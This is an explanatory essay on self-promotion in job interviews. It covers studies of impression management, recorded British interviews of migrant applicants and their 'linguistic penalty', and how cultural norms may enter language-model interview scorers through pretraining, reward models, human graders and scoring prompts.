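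*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combined 42 results from 18 articles. Self-focused tactics, which include self-promotion and a few less common tactics such as intimidation, had a correlation of 0.24 with interview ratings, so they account for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The researchers estimated that the correlation lies between −0.08 and 0.56 in 80% of settings, so self-promotion probably doesn't raise ratings in some places, as seems to have been the case with the Swiss recruiters.

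The correlation was 0.28 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in real hiring, where interviewers have to answer for their choices. Both Canadian results come from simulations, so they may well overstate the effect when a job is at stake. Self-focused tactics correlated at 0.30 with ratings from the interviewer they were aimed at, but only at 0.13 with ratings from an observer, which was not significantly different from zero. Peck and Levashina suggest that employers who see these tactics as a distraction could have one person ask the questions and another do the scoring. Recorded interviews already separate the two jobs, but an employer can undo the benefit by making self-promotion a scoring criterion, as the prompt used by Rao and colleagues does.

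At work, the correlation between self-focused tactics and performance ratings was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Tactics aimed at other people, such as ingratiation, had a higher correlation of 0.25. Peck and Levashina conclude that self-promotion is more effective in interviews than on the job. Their evidence is thin, because the interview correlation of 0.24 is close to 0.18, and the workplace figure comes from only 730 people, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.39. An earlier meta-analysis, *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009), found a much larger difference for impression management in general, with correlations of 0.47 for interviews and 0.15 for job performance.

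Neither comparison shows whether applicants who talk up their achievements in an interview go on to do good work, because the performance figures concern how people present themselves to their bosses once they have the job. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues pointed out this gap in *Shall we Continue or Stop Disapproving of Self-Presentation?* and tried to fill it.

The 92 participants were master's and doctoral students in Switzerland who had jobs or had recently had one. They went through a realistic practice interview for a management trainee post, with about 65 euros for the day's best performers. Their actual supervisors, who knew nothing about the interviews, filled in a questionnaire about their work. Participants who used more impression management got better interview scores, both when they reported it themselves (a correlation of 0.35) and when trained coders rated it from the videos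 (0.20). Neither measure correlated significantly with the supervisors' ratings. The interview score itself had a correlation of only 0.22 with those ratings.

Ingold and colleagues asked mostly about bending the truth, for example whether participants had hidden something to improve their answers. Their result therefore applies more to bending the truth than to honest self-promotion. Even bending the truth was not linked to worse work. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* similarly describes the effects of faking on how well interviews predict performance as "not consistently negative".

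The best evidence in favour of self-promoters comes from Kleinmann and Klehe's *Selling Oneself*. They interviewed 129 people, mostly students and recent graduates, for an imaginary management trainee job and then watched them work for the rest of the day. Participants knew that four of the exercises were tests: two group problems, a negotiation and a presentation. In a fifth, they planned a schedule of events in groups of two or three, unaware that a camera was filming them. Separate teams of observers scored the interview answers, the self-presentation, the open exercises and the secretly filmed one, so no observer's opinion of the interview could influence the marks for the work.

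Participants who had promoted themselves more in the interview did better in both kinds of exercise. When Kleinmann and Klehe included self-promotion and the interview score in the same statistical model, self-promotion still predicted performance and the interview score no longer did.

| Study | Self-presentation | Performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peck and Levashina | Self-focused tactics at work | Ratings at work | 0.18 |
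| Ingold and colleagues | Tactics in the interview, by own report | Supervisor's rating | 0.15 |
| Ingold and colleagues | Tactics in the interview, by trained coders | Supervisor's rating | 0.01 |
| Kleinmann and Klehe | Self-promotion in the interview | Open exercises | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Kleinmann and Klehe | Self-promotion in the interview | Hidden-camera exercise | 0.22 to 0.30 |

The last two studies may have reached different results because they measured performance differently. All five of Kleinmann and Klehe's exercises involved talking to people, and observers rated planning, leadership and cooperation. Someone who speaks confidently in a meeting looks like a leader even if their schedule is poor. That may be part of a manager's job, but an employer can learn little from these exercises about people who work mostly alone. Ingold and colleagues used ratings from supervisors who had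 seen the participants' real work, but with 92 participants they could have missed a modest effect. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.34.

Together, the studies suggest that self-promotion in an interview is weakly linked to performance in jobs that involve a lot of persuading, and perhaps not linked to it in other jobs. They don't support the idea that self-promoters are worse workers. Giving self-promotion a small weight may therefore be defensible for some jobs, but a preference as strong as the Canadian recruiters' seems hard to justify.

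Even if self-promotion predicts job performance, rewarding it may still be unfair to applicants from modest cultures, because a trait can predict performance within a group without explaining differences between groups. Suppose self-promotion has a correlation of 0.2 with performance among people who grew up in the same culture. Suppose also that two groups work equally well, but members of one promote themselves half a standard deviation less on average because they learned as children not to boast. An employer who uses that correlation to predict everyone's performance will wrongly expect the more modest group to perform 0.1 standard deviations worse.

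Neither Ingold and colleagues nor Kleinmann and Klehe compared applicants from different cultures, so they can't show how often this happens. A white paper from SIOP, a professional body for work psychologists, describes much of the research behind recommended interview practice as "Western-centric". Employers can't easily find out from their own records either, because they have no performance ratings for the modest applicants they turned down.

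## How applicants tell stories: recorded job interviews in Britain

Most of the experiments with recruiters used actors or practice interviews. Celia Roberts and Sarah Campbell, who study language at work, filmed real interviews for *Talk on Trial*, a 2006 report for the British government. The jobs, such as sorting mail, packing food and simple reception work, were low-paid and required no qualifications. Roberts reports in *Translating global experience into institutional models of competency* (2012) that the 61 interviews were at supermarkets, a delivery company, a hospital, a further education college, a food processor and a manufacturer. Even for these jobs, the interviews lasted 30 to 50 minutes.

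*Linguistic penalty in the job interview* (Language on the Move, 2014) reports that employers hired around 70% of British-born applicants, both white and non-white, but fewer than half of those born abroad. The 19 applicants born abroad, who came from 15 countries, did worst even though all of them had a professional background or a higher education. Roberts's *Institutions and Linguistic Penalties* presents these results alongside figures for newly qualified doctors applying for further training.

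| Selection for | White British | British minority | Born or trained abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid jobs | about 70% | about 70% | under 50% |
| Medical training posts | 91% (21 of 23) | 77% (33 of 43) | 31% (14 of 45) |

The gap in the first row is uncertain. If 8 of the 19 applicants born abroad succeeded, it would be 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26. The gap among the doctors is too large to be chance, but doctors who trained in different countries may also differ in what they know. ReConnect Africa's *Talking like a manager* summarises a follow-up study of promotion interviews, in which minority candidates born abroad again fared worse than the others.

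### The linguistic penalty

Roberts calls the disadvantage a "linguistic penalty". The term covers everything that makes members of a linguistic minority do less well in selection, including the need to know what kind of answer a question calls for, which even applicants who speak fluent English may not know.

An interviewer at the delivery company asked an applicant from Nigeria, whom Roberts calls Ire, to name an advantage of a repetitive job. The expected answer was that such work is boring but easy to learn, and that a sensible person finds ways to cope. Ire said it keeps you going, doesn't bore you and puts a smile on your face. Asked for a disadvantage, he said he might offend the customers. This exchange was the main reason he ended up a borderline candidate. A successful British-born applicant described painting the giant walls of a warehouse in one colour for three weeks, and joked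 that the ceiling had been a bit of a pleasure because it was a different colour.

Ire was trying to sound keen. *The topicalization of culture in Cambridge undergraduate admissions interviews* (Weston, 2025) reports that Roberts and Campbell call this kind of answer "the immigrant story". Applicants who fear prejudice present themselves as always hardworking and happy to do anything, and interviewers find them insincere. Interviewers also disliked unsupported claims. One applicant lost credit for saying early in an answer that he was not afraid of anything, because he had not yet told a story to support it. Unlike the modest applicant in the Canadian experiment, some migrants in these interviews therefore promoted themselves too openly for British interviewers, who wanted applicants to show their qualities through an example.

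Interviewers rarely explained this preference, but some employers gave them forms with a separate box for each part of a STAR story, which they filled in as the applicant talked. Roberts found that most British applicants, white and minority, told stories that fitted the boxes. Applicants from abroad were less likely to tell a story, or told it in a different order, and some of their boxes stayed empty.

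### Two answers to the same question

A Polish sports teacher, whom Roberts calls Renard, applied to the delivery company. The interviewer had about five minutes for each of five qualities, the second of which was satisfying customers. He asked Renard for a specific example of going out of his way to help a customer.

Renard said he had sold exam-preparation books for children. Many customers were demanding, so he always listened first, asked about their price range and described what the company offered. If he didn't have the right book, he gave them his name and phone number and promised to get back to them when he found one.

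The interviewer asked whether the company told everyone to do this. Renard said that they could, but not always, and began to talk about new products. The interviewer stopped him and asked again whether this was company policy or whether Renard was making his own decisions to help a customer. Renard replied that the company worked with the Polish ministry of education to help children do better. The interviewer asked whether all the sales staff did the same, and Renard agreed. The time was used up, so the interviewer moved on to the next quality.

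In his feedback, the interviewer complained that Renard "generalises a lot", didn't use "the personal pronoun" enough and kept missing the point. The first complaint is fair, since Renard described what he usually did and never picked out one customer. The second is odd, because in the published part of his opening answer Renard says "I" more than a dozen times and "we" about four times. The interviewer seems to have noticed that something personal was missing and mistakenly put it down to pronouns.

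Roberts adds that Renard's old job gave him little to boast about. The ministry set the procedures, so a salesman who improvised would have broken the rules. Renard could have invented an act of initiative, but he truthfully said that everyone did the same.

Trenton, a black British applicant to the same company, got the same question. He described working on the door of a nightclub when a customer lost her purse. He stayed after work to help her report it and wait for the police. His interviewer also asked about set procedures. Trenton said there weren't any, so "I just took it upon my own initiative". The interviewer wrote for eight seconds, then guessed aloud what the club did with lost handbags, and Trenton only had to agree.

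When the interviewer asked for another example, Trenton described his work as a football coach. He told the interviewer to imagine parents arriving late, and said he might wait with the child or let the child phone home. The interviewer wrote for fifteen seconds. Roberts treats Trenton's answers as a full display of the STAR structure, but this one describes no specific event and has no result. It is about as general as Renard's account of his customers. It probably helped that Trenton had already told one proper story, and his interviewer could also picture a football club on a Saturday more easily than a Polish bookseller working under a ministry.

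Renard might have done better with an obvious follow-up such as "Tell me about one of those customers", but the published transcript contains nothing like it. The questions about company policy were meant to get him to talk about his own initiative, but applicants had to guess this. Renard, unlike Trenton, took the questions literally.

### What goes on the form

*Fitting stories into boxes* (Roberts and Campbell, 2005) describes how such interviews get worse as they go on. When an answer went wrong, interviewers gave less support and enforced the required format more strictly, and this happened to the applicants who already found the format hardest. Applicants from abroad also talked more than others, averaging 74% of the talking time, while successful applicants took between 50% and 70%, mostly near 50%. Roberts attributes the difference to the background information that applicants from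 abroad had to supply.

Luis, a man from the Philippines, had been a government land-tax official. His example of a difficult customer was a woman who believed she had been overtaxed, and he needed four and a half minutes to explain his job, her complaint and how he would calm her down. The interviewer then changed the subject without asking how the case ended, so the result was missing from Luis's record.

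The notes can also present a dispute about manner as a finding about the applicant. Suhil, a graduate from India, applied to be a hospital receptionist. He said he had worked as a ward clerk for two years and handled the reception desk. "But that's obviously in India, not here," the interviewer replied, laughing loudly. When he answered that patients are patients, she called it debatable. He then said he had not come to debate but to convince the panel, and he spent the rest of his answer on that point.

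Afterwards, the interviewers agreed that Suhil had shown "no transferable skills", although he had named his most transferable skill and the interviewer had laughed at it. Someone who read only the panel's conclusion would think he had failed to give relevant evidence. In *Decision Making*, a chapter of her 2021 book *Linguistic Penalties and the Job Interview*, Roberts examines how interviewers make decisions in general and argues that official, objective standards hide the subjective judgements behind them.

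### Gumperz and the order of a story

This research grew out of the work of John Gumperz, an American linguist who studied how small habits of speech cause large misunderstandings. In his best-known case, staff at a British airport thought the Indian and Pakistani women who served in their canteen were rude. When the women offered gravy, they said the word with a falling tone instead of the rising one British servers used, so the offer sounded like a statement. WGBH's *Sometimes getting along comes down to how you say gravy* (2014) connects this case with the British job interviews.

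Gumperz called such signals "contextualization cues", because listeners use them to work out what a speaker is doing. He and his colleagues, including Roberts, used "crosstalk" to describe conversations in which each side reads the other's cues by its own rules. *Performance and ethnic style in job interviews* (Akinnaso and Ajirotutu, 1982), a chapter in a book Gumperz edited, uses this approach to analyse practice interviews with 12 African American trainees in Oakland, California, and find out what leads to a poor evaluation.

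Weston says Roberts and Campbell moved attention from the styles of ethnic groups to the demands of the interview itself. They studied only 19 people from 15 countries, so they could hardly have described a Polish or a Filipino style. Roberts says a clash of ethnic cultures can't readily explain what happened to Renard, and she gives more weight to his former workplace. She notes that an applicant from Kerala, an Indian state with a communist government, had similar trouble when he described teamwork on a public literacy project.

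She concedes that narrative habits may have played a part. Earlier researchers had found that some Chinese and Indian speakers of English, and some East Germans, explain the background before making their point. In the clinic example, such a speaker might begin by explaining why there were two reception desks and mention the merged calendars last. An interviewer with five minutes and four boxes to fill in may lose patience before then. But the work on Chinese speakers drew on business discussions rather than job interviews, and the work on East Germans used role-played interviews as well as real ones.

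The best-known contrast in narrative form comes from Sarah Michaels's 1981 study of how six-year-olds in a Californian classroom told the class about things that had happened to them. White children mostly told topic-centred stories, which stay with one object or event and lead to a clear end. Black children more often told topic-associating stories, which move through several episodes and leave the listener to work out the theme that connects them. The teacher's questions helped the first group say more but interrupted the second, much as Renard's interviewer interrupted him. Courtney Cazden and colleagues later played adults versions of both kinds of story with the dialect features removed. White listeners tended to find the topic-associating stories incoherent, while black listeners were more likely to enjoy them.

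That is close to a matched test of narrative form, and it suggests that how coherent a story seems depends partly on the listener. But it concerns children's stories in American schools, so it can't show that black adults tell such stories in job interviews, and Roberts found that most minority British applicants had no trouble with the STAR format. Roberts calls that format "Anglo", after a model of narrative that William Labov and Joshua Waletzky published in 1967. The label is a little misleading, because they built the model partly from stories told by black Americans.

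Interviewers don't always come from the majority culture. Ramsahye (2022), in *Doing cultural fit in job interviews*, studied 30 filmed interviews at a large recruitment agency where both recruiters and applicants came from many backgrounds, so it wasn't obvious whose norms an applicant had to meet. Ramsahye argues that success depended on the recruiter and applicant finding common ground, and that applicants had to play along with a show of friendship from someone who held power over them.

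### Most applicants don't tell a story

Renard's general answer would be less unusual if local applicants usually gave one too. Bangerter, Corvalan and Cavin, in *Storytelling in the Selection Interview* (2014), tested whether they do with 62 applicants, nearly all students, for a real job as a research assistant at a French-speaking Swiss university. Each applicant answered four past-behaviour questions, which asked for a time they had shown skill at communication, persuasion, organisation or handling stress. The interviewer asked no follow-up questions.

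Only 23% of the answers contained a story, which the researchers defined as an account of one particular episode. The most common response, in 76% of answers, was a "pseudo-story" about something that happened repeatedly, such as how the applicant used to deal with customers who left without paying. About 29% included an opinion or statement of values, and the same share included a self-description such as "I'm good at that". An answer could fall into several of these categories.

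When applicants did tell a story, they used an average of 6.8 statements to describe the situation and 3.2 to describe their task and actions. They were young people applying at a local university, so migrants are not the only applicants who give a lot of background.

Bangerter and colleagues then asked professional recruiters to watch the videos and say how strongly they would recommend each applicant. Applicants who told more stories got higher recommendations, and those who described themselves more got lower ones, after accounting for personality, mental ability, length of answer and other differences. Pseudo-stories helped nearly as much as stories. The estimated effects were 28 for stories and 23 for pseudo-stories, on a transformed scale that doesn't translate directly into percentage points, and the difference between them is well within the margin of error. Applicants seem to have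 benefited from describing events of some kind instead of merely claiming a skill.

The evidence for this benefit is not strong. Without the statistical adjustments, the correlation between stories and recommendations was only 0.19, which could be due to chance. The correlation was low partly because applicants who told more stories told fewer pseudo-stories, and pseudo-stories had a benefit too. Still, the full model used 15 variables to explain the ratings of 62 people, and the results of such a model can change considerably with a new sample.

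The study also gives a reason to doubt that a complete story is a sign of ability. Applicants who did better on a test of general mental ability told more pseudo-stories (a correlation of 0.36) and perhaps fewer stories. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these applicants tend to think about their experience more abstractly. Roberts similarly reports that migrants with professional careers described general processes when the interviewer wanted one incident. Some of the mismatch in her recordings may therefore come from education, and British graduates applying for the same jobs might have shown it too.

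How often people tell stories probably also depends on the setting. In an American study from 1995, 23 of 24 interviewees told at least one. Bangerter and colleagues say the two results are hard to compare because the studies were done in different countries, years apart, and may have defined a story differently. Their interview format resembles the recorded interviews that employers now give to software. In that format, nobody would interrupt Renard or help Trenton. When Rao and colleagues had language models score such interviews, they found a gap in storytelling between British and Indian applicants.

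### Fluency, local experience and prejudice

The simplest alternative explanation for the British results is that some applicants spoke weaker English. Renard's speech is full of hesitations and grammatical slips, and he may have missed the words "specific instance". Roberts's best evidence against this explanation comes from fluent speakers, such as Suhil and a doctor who had studied in Spain and failed an oral examination for membership of a medical college. An examiner asked her why doctors visit mothers after a birth. He wanted her to justify the use of a doctor's time, but she began by saying that doctors get paid for it. The examiners blamed her failure on language problems, although according to Roberts her slips were rare and minor. These cases show that fluency is not always enough, but not how much of the overall gap would disappear if everyone spoke English equally well.

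Work experience is even harder to separate from culture, because only two of the 19 applicants born abroad had worked in Britain for any substantial time. Nearly all the applicants who might have told stories in a foreign way were therefore also describing foreign jobs. To separate the two, researchers would need migrants with long British careers, or British people who had worked only abroad. Overqualification could also matter, since a manager might reject a former tax official for a delivery job because he seems likely to leave, and would have no reason to say so on the form.

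*Ethnic minority applicants face discrimination at job interviews over experience and languages* (Fuller, 2006) quotes Roberts as saying that the study found no overt discrimination by interviewers. The similar success of white and minority British applicants also suggests that skin colour alone did not decide the results. Prejudice against foreigners could still have decided them, and it is hard to see the laughter at Suhil's Indian hospital as neutral. Language on the Move argues that racism would push migrants into low-paid jobs, not keep them out, but an employer with enough local applicants can turn migrants away from any job. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government research shows racial discrimination in recruitment* describes a government test in which employers responded to matched applications before hearing anyone speak. Applicants with white British names sent nine applications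 for each positive response, while equally good applicants with ethnic minority names sent sixteen.

The recordings are most useful for showing the order of events. Suhil's answer, for example, went wrong only after the interviewer had laughed at his experience. But there are too few applicants to tell how much of the gap in success comes from storytelling, English, experience or prejudice, and these problems may also make each other worse.

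Roberts and Campbell also did not follow anyone into the job, so they can't say whether the best storytellers were better at work such as sorting mail. Roberts told Fuller that many rejected applicants had "the work skills for the job, but not the job interview English". That is plausible for people with degrees applying to pack boxes, but the interviews did not test those skills. Her main recommendation was that employers consider ways to test them, such as having applicants try the work.

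## How one culture's norms get into an automated scorer

Some of the British interviewers filled in a form with a box for each part of a STAR story, and so applied a norm that someone else had chosen. Written criteria can pass a norm to an automated scorer in the same way. The scorer may also have learned a norm earlier, from the text its developers first trained it on or from the ratings that people and other models later gave its answers.

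### The text a model reads first

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers don't specify what a good interview answer is at this stage. But if most of the pages about interviews are career advice that praises the "I" account, the model is more likely to produce a high score when an employer later asks it to grade such an answer. This mechanism is plausible but hard to observe directly.

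Much of the text is American. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that about 51.3% of the content in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, sat on servers in the United States. India came second with 3.4%. A server's location doesn't show where the author lives, since an Indian blogger may well use an American host.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied who writes web text more directly, by collecting 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Most of the sites they could link to a country were American or British. They then tested the filters that developers use to remove poor text before training. One common set of rules, based on features such as length and repetition, removed 30% of pages from South Asian sites and 26% from North American ones. This raises the ratio of North American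 to South Asian pages by about 6%, which is trivial next to the fifteen-to-one ratio in the C4 estimate. Occupation made a larger difference. The same rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites but only 17% from those of executive coaches, some of whom presumably write about how to make a good impression at work.

National norms can be traced through the whole of training, at least for spelling and vocabulary. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as "color" and "colour", and counted them in training data. The American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and in all 21 datasets for later training, where they made up 76% of occurrences. Models also assigned higher probabilities to American forms than to British ones in otherwise equivalent sentences. They wrote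 American English by default, and sometimes even when asked for British English.

Spelling shows that a norm can pass through every stage without anyone deciding that it should, though spelling hardly matters for scoring a spoken answer. The same count would be much harder to do for self-presentation, because "I merged the calendars" and "we combined the calendars" differ in information as well as style, while "color" and "colour" mean the same thing.

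### Ratings of the model's answers

After pretraining, developers usually collect comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. They train a reward model to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with a high reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the result of this adjustment has the form

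$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model responds to prompt *x* with *y*, *r* is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula shows how a preference from pretraining can survive. Suppose the original model is three times as likely to give a confident interview answer a 4 as a 3. If β is 1, the reward for the 3 must be about 1.1 higher than the reward for the 4 to make the two scores equally likely. If the raters never dealt with interview answers and the reward is the same for both scores, the model remains three times as likely to give the 4.

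Developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which can also affect how it scores answers. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons. The gap narrowed during training, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A clear gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another developer's pair of reward models, which were trained with a different method.

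Agency words are close to the vocabulary of self-promotion, so a scorer built on Llama might rate the "I" account higher than one built on Gemma would. The experiment can't confirm this, because scoring the word "success" highly is very different from grading an interview. The difference between Llama and Gemma does complicate the idea of a single American bias, since their makers, Meta and Google, are both American. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma.

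### Graders in the United States and India

A company can also train a scorer directly on interviews that people have graded. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues studied this process in a 2022 Brookings working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*. They worked with Aspiring Minds, a hiring-test company that employed two of the researchers.

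The company created its original training data by having people with experience in personnel work or training in psychology rate videos of applicants. At least three people rated each video, and the company averaged their ratings. It discarded ratings that agreed too little with the others, using cutoffs of 0.5 for the correlation and one point on a five-point scale for the average difference. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove the ratings of someone who values modesty when the other raters value confidence.

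The researchers used 100 interviews with Indian applicants, who had answered recorded questions in English for up to a minute each. The graders were 926 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 1,133 people in India with full-time jobs and experience in personnel work. Each grader got three random interviews as text, sound or video, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire each applicant. The graders also filled in questionnaires about their own attitudes and ways of deciding. The table shows how their questionnaire answers were related to their ratings.

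| Graders who... | American graders | Indian graders |
|---|---|---|
| trusted their feelings more | Higher grades | Higher grades |
| looked for the best option, not a good-enough one | Higher grades | Higher grades |
| thought their own culture superior | Higher grades | Higher grades |
| were more patriotic | Lower grades | No clear difference |
| favoured hierarchy and authority more | Higher grades | No clear difference |
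| supported women's rights more | No clear difference | Lower grades |

The paper contradicts itself on whether Americans who were better with numbers gave higher or lower grades, so the table leaves that trait out.

These results show that a grade depends partly on who gives it, but they are weak evidence about national culture. The Americans were ordinary online workers and the Indians had hiring experience, so expertise could explain any difference between the two groups. Only 317 of the 1,133 Indians passed the attention checks, though the researchers report that excluding the others didn't change the results. The analysis of graders also omitted the people who read the interviews as text, the condition closest to what a language model scorer receives.

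Teodorescu and colleagues did not train a model on either country's grades, but a simple formula shows what such a model would learn. Suppose a grade is

$$\text{grade} = a + w\,x$$

where *x* is the number of times an applicant states an achievement, *a* is how lenient the grader is, and *w* is what each statement is worth to that grader. A model trained to predict the grades ends up with roughly the average *a* and the average *w* of its graders.

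Most of the differences in the table concern *a*. If patriotic Americans mark everyone down by half a point, a model trained on their grades will do the same, and the applicants will stay in the same order. A norm about self-promotion would enter through *w*, which the study did not measure. Suppose American graders add 0.3 points for each statement of achievement and Indian graders add 0.1. A model trained on American grades would then score an applicant who makes five such statements 0.6 points higher than one who makes three. With a model trained on Indian grades, the difference would be 0.2 points. If three quarters of the training grades were American and the rest Indian, it would be 0.5.

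Differences in graders' leniency can still produce a gap between groups if graders only score applicants from their own country. If Indian graders are stricter than American ones, a model trained on their grades could learn to give lower scores to Indian turns of phrase.

Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm they tested corrected several of the graders' biases, but their test doesn't show this. They subtracted each grader's rating from the algorithm's score and found that the effects of patriotism and other traits changed sign. The algorithm gives an applicant the same score whoever the grader is, so the subtraction reverses the signs automatically, as it would if the algorithm gave every applicant a 5.

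An employer using a language model can write its criteria in a prompt instead of using graders. The *w* for self-promotion then depends partly on how the prompt is worded, as with the criteria Rao and colleagues used for British and Indian interviews. If the criteria are vague, such as "communicates well", the score depends more on the model's existing leanings.

### Whose values the models express

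The best-known attempt to locate those leanings is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from international values surveys and placed the answers on a map with 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. Self-expression here means things like tolerance, trust and support for gender equality, not self-promotion.

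All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan. Telling it to answer as a person from a particular country reduced its average distance to the countries' real positions from 2.42 to 1.57 units, but the distance for Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models, several of them small or old. The ten that answered enough questions all fell in the self-expression half of the map, but their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, rewording and chance produced more variation than there was between models. This makes it hard to rank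 the models by how Western they are, but it doesn't refute a shared lean, because models that all lean the same way will differ little from one another.

Newer models come close to a country's survey results when the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. On their map, which uses a smaller scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. Without a country in the prompt, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24. Four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia, and the models' picture of a country was on average 4.5 to 7 years out of date.

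Employers can't easily use this in hiring. Telling a scorer that an applicant is Thai might make it penalize Thai manners less, but it would also make the scorer more likely to treat the applicant as an average Thai.

### The 2026 audit of individualism

A model's answers to a survey may differ from what it does when someone asks for help. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept a marriage one's family wants, leave ageing parents for a job abroad, or tell a manager that a decision is wrong. Two other language models graded the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

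To separate language from nationality, the audit used four versions of each dilemma, in English and in the user's language, each with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". Any difference between the two versions that name the country comes from the language. Writing in the user's own language moved Claude 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 0.14 points towards individualism, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. Naming the country had a larger effect. In English, the average grade fell from 4.23 with no country to 3.71 with one, and to 3.05 for users who said they were Indian.

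The audit found that the advice was, on average, 0.76 points more individualist than the survey measure of values in the user's country. The gap was 0.82 for India and 1.85 for Nigeria, the two countries that the audit classes as most collectivist. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the measure, by 0.43 points.

These gaps are unreliable because, of the five World Values Survey questions behind them, only the one on religion measures what the audit uses it to measure. For advice on a woman's career after marriage, the audit uses question 75 to measure attitudes to gender roles, but that question is about confidence in universities. Question 71, used to measure deference to authority, is about confidence in the government. The "divorce" question is about respect for authority, and the "obedience" question is about whether men make better business executives.

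The audit also seems to contain a scaling error. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry for the American data, gives the number of people who chose each answer to question 71. Their answers average about 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the audit lists 4.10. It appears to have assigned a 1 to the lowest of its ten countries and a 5 to the highest, which exaggerates the differences between them.

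Comparisons of the advice itself don't depend on the survey. The models gave more collectivist advice to Indians than to users who named no country, though the grading prompt included the user's country, which may have influenced the grades. The audit can't show whether that advice was still too individualist for India.

The audit also found that advice on confronting a manager was less individualist than advice on questioning a doctor. The wrong label can't explain this difference, because the audit compares both with the same survey question. A model's advice may favor personal choice in marriage but caution with a boss.

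### From values to scores

Even a well-measured lean towards individualism would not show that a model marks down modest applicants, because individualism in these tests means letting people make their own choices, and someone can value that and still dislike boasters. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's values were closest to those of the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland. Swiss and Icelandic applicants reported very little exaggeration in the dice surveys, and Swiss recruiters had almost no preference between the self-promoting applicant and the modest one. If a model scored interviews the way people in those countries would, it might treat the American style as excessive.

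A model's stated values are also a poor guide to what it does. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in settings from 12 countries, then had them choose between an action that fitted each value and one that went against it. On a measure where 1 means values and actions match perfectly, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at about 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18. Several models were less consistent in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite other studies in which the correlation between models' values and their choices or behaviour was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, values account for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Most of these results come from older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

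Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour, and they worried more about models changing how people write than about scoring. An interview scorer also has instructions, so a model told to award points for self-promotion can do so whatever its own values are. Tests in which models grade interview answers are therefore much better evidence of bias than any map of the models' values.

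### Tracing a score to its source

None of these studies traces an interview score back to training data. Christian and colleagues come closest in method, because they kept the later ratings the same and changed the pretrained model. But the models they compared, Llama and Gemma, differ in many ways besides the cultures in their training text, and the task was not an interview.

A study that did this would need a model with public training data, so that researchers could change one factor at a time. They could pretrain one copy on the full collection and another on a version that replaces American career advice with other text of the same length. They would then train two versions of each copy further, one on ratings from Americans and one on ratings from, say, Indians of similar age and hiring experience. All four models would score the same answers twice, once with criteria that mention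 self-promotion and once with criteria that don't.

The answers would have to come in pairs that state the same facts, like the two accounts of the clinic's calendars. If the "I" account lost much of its advantage when the career advice was missing, regardless of the ratings and criteria used, pretraining would be a source of the preference. If the advantage changed mainly with the raters' nationality, the later training would be the more likely source. Recruiters from both countries would also need to grade the same pairs to provide a human baseline.

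Pretraining even a small model several times is expensive, and small models may not grade interviews well enough for the result to apply to large ones. Employers who use a commercial model can't run the experiment because they have no access to its training data. But they can change the criteria and score the same answers again, which would at least show how much of a preference comes from their own instructions.

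## British and Indian interviews scored by GPT-4o and Gemini

Rao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether language models score interviews from different countries differently. They recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in Britain and Ireland, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score the anonymised transcripts. The transcripts from Britain and Ireland scored higher, and the researchers suggest that the models give higher scores to Western ways of speaking. They call the study an illustrative exploration, not a definitive assessment of any model.

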